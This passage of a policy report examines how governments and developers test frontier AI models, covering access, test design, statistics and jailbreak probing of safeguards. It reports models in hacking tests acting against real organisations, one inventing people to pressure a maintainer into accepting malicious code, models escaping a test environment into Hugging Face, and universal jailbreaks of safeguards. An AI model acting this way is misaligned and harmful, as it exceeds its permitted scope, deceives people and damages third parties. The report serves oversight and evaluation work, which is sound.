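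On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but representatives of the president and of both companies had not yet responded to its questions.

For at least two and a half weeks, Britain seems to have been unable to test the newest American models before release, though it had the same testers, tools and budget as before. AISI could still test a model once it was on general sale, as any customer can. It could also test models that anyone can download, but these lag behind closed models. In the summer AISI had found that two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

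The episode strengthens the case for giving Britain a legal right of access. But a British law would bind the companies and not the White House, and a developer that couldn't satisfy both governments could keep its model off the British market. The EU would face the same difficulty with a model supplied only to American organisations, unless the developer also sold another configuration of it in Europe. Without a right of access, skilled testers depend on the developer's consent and, if they are foreign, on its government's consent too.

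### When a test does harm

A government that gets access to a model also takes on the risk that its tests will hurt somebody. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. It tested seven models in 122 runs, gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

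In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, by AISI's count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

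AISI's staff stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had general security monitoring but did not monitor the tests as they ran. It said it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some of the task instructions were also wrong, which led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. These errors only partly explain the behaviour, since the model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

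*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. Testers cannot rely on the model to keep a test within bounds, and AISI (2026) concluded that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

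AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. The pause overlapped with the American request, so for part of September AISI could neither get the newest American models early nor run its riskiest tests on the models it had.

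Developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates models. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

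AISI had misjudged what models would do with an internet connection, and Anthropic had not known that its models had one. AISI noticed its problem within about three days, but one of Anthropic's went unnoticed for about seven months. These cases are too few to show which kind of tester is safer, but they give no reason to think that governments are more careless than developers.

### Secure government premises, or fewer testers

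Supporters of in-house testing say that some tests should be run in a government building. Intelligence agencies know things about real attackers that they cannot share with a private laboratory, and AISI has argued that state testers are uniquely able to bring national security information into their evaluations. Results also need protection, because a report on a model's weak points would be very useful to an attacker. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access adds to each kind of security risk, and for access to evaluation results they rated the risk of accidental exposure as high.

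The argument on the other side is that every additional tester is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose each organisation with access has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and that the chances are independent. With one tester the risk is 2 percent, and with five it is nearly 10 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 0.096.

The 2 percent figure is made up, but leaks do happen. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

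Both arguments depend on the level of access. Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every type of access, with the most in altering a model's internals and comparatively little in questioning it. A tester who only sends questions to the developer's computers has no weights to lose, although someone who stole the tester's login could train an imitation on the model's answers. For this kind of testing, a secure building protects the government's questions and results more than it protects the model. If the government asks for the weights, securing the building and limiting the number of copies matter far more.

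The regulator could also use another organisation's secure premises. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on developers for money.

A more secure facility would not have prevented AISI's incident, since no model broke out of its test environment and the institute itself had allowed the internet connection. How staff set up and monitored the tests mattered more. Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are also routine, such as logins that expire automatically and access limited to the task. A small regulator could manage these, but it would also have to consider what a model can learn from inside a test. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed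 test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Assessors inside the company

Sending testers to the developer is another way to get deeper access without making more copies of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in the company's offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Most outside evaluators have so far tested models through an interface before release, so they learn little about how well a company controls the AI agents it uses internally.

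METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two groups could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

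The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be there continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and would have to give a reason whenever it refused access. Serious problems that the company failed to fix should go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

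On-site testing lets the developer keep physical control of its systems, but assessors will come across more trade secrets than remote testers would, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, restricting what they can take away and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

They also note that on-site inspection is common in banking, nuclear power and meat production. But the American laws they cite for those industries cover public officials who have a legal right to enter, whereas METR was invited. The comparison therefore supports putting government inspectors in a developer's offices at least as much as private ones. A regulator with no testers could instead rely on private assessors' reports, if the law required companies to let the assessors in.

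Embedded assessors could read the records of abandoned tests and see a model months before its launch, well ahead of the American 30-day window. They would be less suited to running a secret government test, because the questions would have to pass through the developer's machines, where its staff might see them. Remote testing by government staff carries the same risk unless the two sides agree on what the developer may record. To keep its questions entirely to itself, a government would have to run the model on its own computers. It would need the weights to do that, and developers have more reason to refuse this than any other kind of access.

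## Running a test so that a low score means something

A government that has access to a model still has to test it well. To find out whether the model can break into computers without human help, officials might use a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a string of text (the flag) in a computer system and the model has to find it by exploiting the system's weaknesses. A model that returns the flag almost certainly has the skill, unless it found the answer online or in a file that the testers forgot to remove. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of budget, lacked a tool it needed or been given a broken task. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones, and developers rely on low scores when they argue that a model is safe to release.

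### From choosing tasks to reading the records

Testers first choose the tasks, and this choice can affect the score more than anything they do later. In July 2025, staff from AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two public sets of capture-the-flag hacking tasks on two openly released models. One of them, called Model E in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), succeeded in about 68 percent of its attempts on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, but in only about 10 percent on Cybench, a harder set of 40. A government that had used Cybench alone would have concluded that the model was a poor hacker. The tasks also have to test the kind of hacking the government is worried about, because a model can be good at one kind and bad at another.

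Next, the testers connect the model to tools. A model on its own only produces text, so software known as a scaffold passes its commands to a computer and sends back the results. The July 2025 testers gave the models a command line and a tool for running Python programs, then took one or the other away. Success rates fell only slightly, because the models used whichever tool remained to do the other's job. But without the Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as much text on Intercode. Under a tight limit on text, the missing tool could have produced a low score.

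Testers need to do their elicitation, such as tuning prompts and settings, on separate tasks from those used for the final score, or that score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU, lists reusing the tuning tasks for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it recommends a handful of tasks for a first look, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported result. On a set the size of Intercode, that split would avoid an inflated score but leave only 16 to 24 tasks for the result, making it less precise.

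Testers then run each task several times, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They keep a full record of every attempt, and reading the records of the failures is the main way to find out whether the test was fair. In July 2025, the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Model E and Model F both failed another task in all ten attempts. The records showed a model trying to download a file that the test machine could not reach, although the testers could open it in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and a stronger model might have found a way round the faults, but the testers could not have detected the faults from the scores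 alone.

Comparing a model with human experts helps to show what its score means. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated corporate network, the best run by any model completed 22 of 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about six for the part that the model completed. The model therefore completed 69 percent of the steps, but those steps account for only about 43 percent of the expert's time. If officials are worried about novices, testers should compare the model with novices instead. Testers also have to decide how much time the human participants get, whether they may search the internet and whether to give them a reason to try hard.

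Thorough testing takes time, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) initially planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to bring in specialists for slower work only if the first results were concerning or surprising. Under this plan, a weak automated test could produce a falsely low score that nobody investigates further. AISI treated it as an open question how far the quick tests could replace the slow ones.

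### How much budget is enough

Until late 2025, raising the limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could use rarely changed the result, because most models strayed from the task or kept repeating themselves. In the July 2025 tests, Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes.

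Newer models make much better use of a large budget of tokens or turns. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that compressed the history of the attempt, since a model can take in only so much text at once. Every model improved with a larger budget, but the recent ones improved more and could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

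Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or between 5 and 6 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt. If the pattern continued, going from 50 million to 100 million would add roughly the same gain but take 50 million extra tokens.

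The cost is still modest for a government. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000 per model. To decide how large a token budget to allow, Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

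The study covered only hacking, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. The two organisations also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold. But when testers raised the budget on the cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

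If a regulator had concluded from the July 2025 tests that 2.5 million tokens was plenty and written that figure into a legal standard, it would have underestimated the models released four months later. It would be safer to require testers to show how the score changes with the token budget.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose one model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task and another in six. Ten attempts are too few to show that the second model is better. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten, it runs from about 7 percent to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, a tester would see three or more successes only about one time in 40, and if it were 65 percent, three or fewer would be equally rare.

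| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the models directly. If both models were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 attempts with each model.

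The first row of the table matters most for safety. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of 31 percent, because

(1 − 0.31)^10 ≈ 0.025.

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail every attempt in about 60 percent of ten-attempt tests. But an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need to see 72 straight failures to bring the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate down to 5 percent.

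These sums apply to repeated attempts at a single task. Officials usually want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, so the number of different tasks matters too. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the set represents. The second figure is less certain, because a different set might have been easier or harder. When NIST's statisticians analysed 22 models on three public tests, some pairs of models clearly differed on the fixed questions but not on the wider range. In the July 2025 tests, going from one attempt per task to five made the average score steadier, but going from five to ten added little. Beyond five attempts, testers would probably learn more by adding tasks.

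### Skill that people cannot write down

Most of the advice so far can be written down in a manual. Supporters of in-house testing say that a manual is not enough, because good testers also rely on tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to explain how.

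The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) found the same thing in physics laboratories. For *The TEA Set*, he studied groups trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He visited seven laboratories in Britain and five in North America. Much had been published on the laser by then, but nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired somebody from one. One British group built what seemed an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work and gave up.

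Part of the difficulty was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists published enough to show they had done something, but never enough for others to do it. The more interesting difficulty was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another group found impossible. An American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and these worked well. The length of one wire, however, did matter. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), people working from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire connecting it too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser knew to mount the component close to the electrode.

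Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on in person but have not, or cannot, set out in words or diagrams. A better manual will teach regulators what testers merely haven't written down, but officials will have to learn the rest by working with people who can already run the tests.

Unlike laser builders, AI testers also can't always tell whether a test has worked. A working laser of this kind could make the laboratory wall smoke, so its builders knew when they had succeeded. Collins contrasts this with early gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists disagreed about whether there was anything to detect, so they could not tell a good detector from a bad one. A successful hacking attempt is like the laser, because finding the flag shows that the test worked. A failed attempt is more like a detector that detects nothing, because either the model or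 the test could be at fault.

### What government testers learned by doing it

The international network's joint tests are the best public evidence on whether evaluation is really like this. Britain, Singapore and the United States led a pilot in November 2024, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described as a "proof-of-concept". The second exercise, from February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, included the hacking tests and a separate part, led by Singapore, on whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information when working in different languages. The organisers cared more about finding problems with the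 methods than about the scores.

The teams found many faults in their own tests. For the fraud and leakage tests, they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. Sometimes they translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, and the tool failed. A simulated search tool for GitHub, the software-sharing site, did not accept a common search format that agents tended to use. The first instructions for the AI models that marked the results listed only ways to fail, so the testers had to rewrite them. Even then, one marking model disagreed with human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. One task required an agent to transfer money out of stolen accounts, and the marking models classed the request as harmless.

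A low score for harmful behaviour could also mislead. When agents working for an honest user came across a malicious instruction planted in a file or web page, they seemed safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, since many more of their tool calls had failed. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

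In the hacking tests, some choices that the testers expected to matter did not. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, mattered for only one model. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent, while Model F's barely changed. This is probably because Model F was running with two other settings that limited its randomness, and Model E was not. A reader who knew only the temperature might have concluded that the models themselves differed. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, an error that a careful reader can catch without running any tests.

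The teams improved with practice. After the second exercise, they used two marking models instead of one and stopped showing human markers the AI's verdict on the main marking sheet. After the third, they recommended trying out settings on a few tasks first and checking that every task is solvable. The testers set out to design more realistic tasks and tools in a follow-up to the third exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*.

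Nobody had written these lessons down, although nearly all of them fit into a sentence or two. The network has since put many of them in its guide. But people had to run tests to discover them, and will presumably have to run more to discover what goes wrong with the next generation of models.

### Whether officials must have run tests to judge them

The argument for hands-on experience is that an official who has never run a test will accept results that an experienced tester would question. Whether a low score is convincing depends on how hard the testers tried and whether anything broke. A written report cannot cover every detail that mattered, partly because its writers may not know which ones did. People learn which details to suspect when their own tests go wrong.

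Collins's electrodes are good evidence for the second step. The third is weaker, because there may be other ways to learn what to suspect, as the Canadian team's work suggests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises, and found no record of Canada running a model in any of them. Yet Canadian staff, who had checked the translations and marked the records of two models on 156 tasks each, noticed that poor Farsi could look like safety.

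Collins and his colleague Robert Evans later argued that people can learn to talk competently about a specialist skill without being able to practise it. They call this "interactional expertise", and it takes long contact with people who have the skill. This suggests that a regulator's staff could learn to judge tests by working alongside testers and reading a great many records, but would be less likely to learn by reading only finished reports.

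Free software has also made testing much easier to learn. With Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, a tester can set up tasks, connect a model to tools, score its answers and keep full records without writing the basic code. Inspect includes many public tests, and Singapore offers a similar framework called Moonshot. But a shared framework cannot remove every hidden difference. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen public tests and compared each answer's score with the official one. Some scores did not match, and the paper traced one mismatch to a change in the order of the data rows.

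There are many written guides to testing, but they leave out much of the work. *Evaluation Cards* collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies, and far more of them concerned reporting a test than carrying it out. The network's guide does explain how to carry out a test, but it doesn't cover designing new tests, testing safeguards or interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. It also advises testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with published ones, such as the developer's. This check will catch a badly configured model, but not a weakness that the regulator's test shares with the developer's. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) does have a section on analysing results, but it too covers only automated benchmarks.

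AI agents might eventually make much of this skill unnecessary. They can already write test code, run it and search the records for faults. In *ReproBridge* (2026), an agent working without human guidance turns a machine-learning paper and its code into a package that others can rerun. Other models then try to use the package in fresh sessions, and a further model audits their work. Raising a token budget takes no particular technical skill, according to the cyber-range study. But somebody has to check the agents, as METR and Redwood Research found in their work at OpenAI. The network tells testers who scan records with AI to compare a sample of the AI's findings with human judgements, which requires people who can judge the records well.

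Joint exercises also give regulators practice, but not every member gets the same experience. The EU's AI Office was one of three bodies that ran the July 2025 hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found that Singapore ran them and that the scoring used Singapore's methods. Kenya, like Canada, has no model runs on record. The researchers could not tell whether either country had chosen this role.

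### How to measure the tacit part

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a tester's skill is tacit. The joint exercises could not, because they were not designed to compare experienced teams with beginners. A direct experiment would give both kinds of team the same model, tasks, written guide, software and budget. If the beginners got about as much out of the model as the experienced testers, the tacit part would be small. If they scored much lower, researchers could let some of them spend a week with an experienced team and see whether the gap closed. Giving other beginners a longer manual instead would show whether the missing knowledge could have been written down.

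Another approach uses AI agents as the beginners. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), researchers ask an agent to reproduce published astronomy results and record which missing steps it has to recover for itself. The same method would work on a test report. Every choice the agent had to guess is missing from the report, and if a wrong guess changes the score, the choice mattered. This would not show whether the report's authors could have included the missing information.

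Neither experiment shows directly whether an official can judge somebody else's test. To find out, researchers could take a set of real test reports and plant faults in some of them, such as a misnamed file, too small a budget or tuning on the final tasks. They would then ask experienced testers, well-read officials and AI agents to find the faults. If the officials did nearly as well as the testers, the case for making officials run tests would be much weaker. The researchers should provide the full records in some trials and only the summary in others, since officials might do badly only because a summary leaves out the evidence. A regulator could try this on its own staff before deciding how many testers to hire.

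## Probing a model's safeguards

A hacking test with the safeguards off shows what a model could do for a criminal who got past them. Officials also need to know how hard that is. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, was Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so if those were easy to bypass, any customer would in effect have Mythos 5.

### Layers of defence

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard so that an attacker who beats one still has to beat the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical set. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Software also scans every conversation for biology and hacking, and passes anything relevant to a second AI model, which can block the answer. This monitoring caught about 95 percent of difficult biological test cases and 81 percent of difficult hacking test cases. OpenAI also reviews the accounts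 of people who keep probing, and can ban them.

A jailbreak is a way round these defences. A narrow jailbreak works for one answer or task, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that a hacker would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attack would take far more effort if each exchange required a new jailbreak.

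A tester measuring capability helps the model do its best on a set of tasks, whereas a tester probing safeguards plays an attacker and looks for something the defenders missed. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is a poor measure of its safety, because a real attacker will keep rewording a request until something works. Testers therefore often measure how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

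Testers also have to check that the jailbroken model is still useful, since some attacks make a model worse at its task. The best attack that OpenAI found by automated search had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the attack and 83.6 percent without it. Finally, testers should measure how often the safeguards stop harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak.

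### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI published the best-known figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. It had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken models gave answers almost as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards.

But breaking safeguards had become harder in some cases. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new attack, or about 40 times as much effort. AISI offered this pair as an example, so the figure is not an industry average.

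Progress outside biology was much slower. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards also varied between developers. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to break. AISI thought the difference came mostly from how much work a company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

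Models that anyone can download are especially hard to protect from misuse. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have.

Measuring how long experts take to break a model's safeguards is useful even if they always succeed, because AISI expects novices to take far longer than its own staff. Strong safeguards on the leading models can also delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

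Later results don't show as clear a trend. In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to The Decoder. It found more for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. AISI took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Fable 5 may have been the first exception to AISI's record, although testing was still under way at launch.

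AISI warned against comparing Fable's times with those of other models, because the testing window was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. Nobody has published a like-for-like follow-up to the comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours. To produce one, testers of similar skill would have to attack each new model with similar access and the same goal.

### Finding, repairing and testing again

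Testers who find a jailbreak normally report it to the developer with enough detail to reproduce it. The developer then repairs the weakness, for example by retraining a filter, and the testers attack again. A repair may block the exact attack in the report but not a slight variation on it.

OpenAI and AISI went through several such rounds on GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the monitoring model's reasoning and live feedback on what the filters had flagged, none of which a criminal would see. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones.

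This work goes better when the same testers return, because they know what broke last time and can tell whether a repair was narrow. One reason OpenAI gives for using the same private firms at many launches is that they do not have to start from scratch with each model. A regulator that hired a new contractor for every model would lose much of this knowledge, but it could avoid that by hiring the same one each time. The need for continuity is therefore a weak argument for using government staff in particular.

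The cycle continues after release, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

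Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is true, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. A government with its own testers could check by putting the same requests to the other models. Otherwise, it would have to trust a company whose product it had just forced off the market, or find outsiders to run the tests.

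There is no accepted scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. Somebody has to try the jailbreak to check the first three scores.

### Whom the system cards credit

In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards mostly support this. OpenAI credits AISI with finding universal jailbreaks in every round and does not mention CAISI. Anthropic credits AISI in its chapter on hacking, and neither that chapter nor the table of contents mentions CAISI. However, the safeguard findings in Anthropic's card describe a single jailbreak that AISI gradually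 extended, so "multiple" overstates them.

CAISI had done some testing. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In another statement that month, Anthropic said the US government was among those who had attacked Fable's safeguards before launch. OpenAI listed CAISI and AISI as outside testers of hacking ability in its April card for GPT-5.5.

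CAISI may have found nothing, or may have reported its findings privately. It has a much smaller staff than AISI, and Transformer reported that the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. It could also be the unnamed "external partner" that, according to Anthropic's card, tested Fable's safeguards, but the card doesn't confirm this. Readers of the card can see roughly how long AISI spent and what it failed to do, but for CAISI they have only Anthropic's summary of its opinion, in a post announcing that Fable was back on sale.

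### Government staff, bounty hunters and hired firms

Part of the case for government testers is that judging a model's answers may require secret knowledge. When a jailbroken model answers a question about a pathogen, someone has to decide whether the answer is dangerous, because the model may comply but give wrong or unusable instructions. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture this difference. Government weapons scientists may know which instructions would work, and may be forbidden to tell a private firm.

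There is little public evidence on how much this matters. Private testers already handle some sensitive material. OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving new biological threats and shared the details only with a few trusted outsiders. Anthropic used a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, with specialists in biological defence, to probe Mythos 5's knowledge. A government can also give contractors security clearance, but it may still not want to share its most sensitive knowledge with them.

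Secret knowledge also helps with only part of the job. Testers can use it to choose what to ask and to judge the answers, but getting past a filter mostly takes skill with AI models. Nothing in AISI's published findings on GPT-5.6 or Fable suggests that its staff needed classified information to break the hacking safeguards, though a finding that depended on such information would probably not appear in a public card. The argument from secrecy is therefore stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, and it could justify a small group of cleared specialists working with outside attackers.

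Government staff also do not depend on the developer for their next contract, as a hired firm may. But AISI needs developers' goodwill to get models early, so it too has a reason not to upset them. Bounty hunters earn money by succeeding, so they have a reason to push hard where a contractor might be cautious, but the developer still decides which tasks count and what access they get.

Anthropic's card lets readers compare what these groups found. Some groups attacked Fable 5, and others attacked the older Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards. All the results concern hacking.

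| Testers | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five trying another method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw; several simpler tasks; some single answers |
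| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| ALICE | Not stated | No completed task, but signs of inconsistent blocking |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Nothing |

AISI and Trajectory Labs got furthest in breaking the safeguards. Trajectory Labs is a private company, so these results support using skilled testers with several days to work more strongly than they support using government staff. Participants in the public bounty put in far more hours but found little. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they reported. OpenAI did not publish how many universal jailbreaks they found, so outsiders cannot compare their results with AISI's.

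The Amazon researchers found their jailbreak after all this testing of Fable. Even if the jailbreak was minor, a regulator would want to hear about such discoveries. The regulator could learn of them without employing any testers by requiring developers to accept reports from the public and pass on the serious ones.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack, like a low score on a capability test, is harder to interpret than a success. The safeguard may be strong, or the attackers may have lacked time, skill or access, or the model may have been unable to do the task even without the safeguard. Anthropic guarded against this last possibility by choosing tasks that its older models could usually complete.

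The public bounty is a good example of how much the details matter. Suppose that every hour of attack had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If the average time needed were 330 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be only about 5 percent:

e^(−1000/330) ≈ 0.05.

On that assumption, a regulator could be fairly confident that the true average was longer. But hours spent on different kinds of attack are not equivalent. The bounty's 1,000 hours covered about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 36 seconds each, while specialists may spend days building a single attack. Participants also could not use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after the filter had blocked them, as Anthropic acknowledged, but a real attacker might be able to do both.

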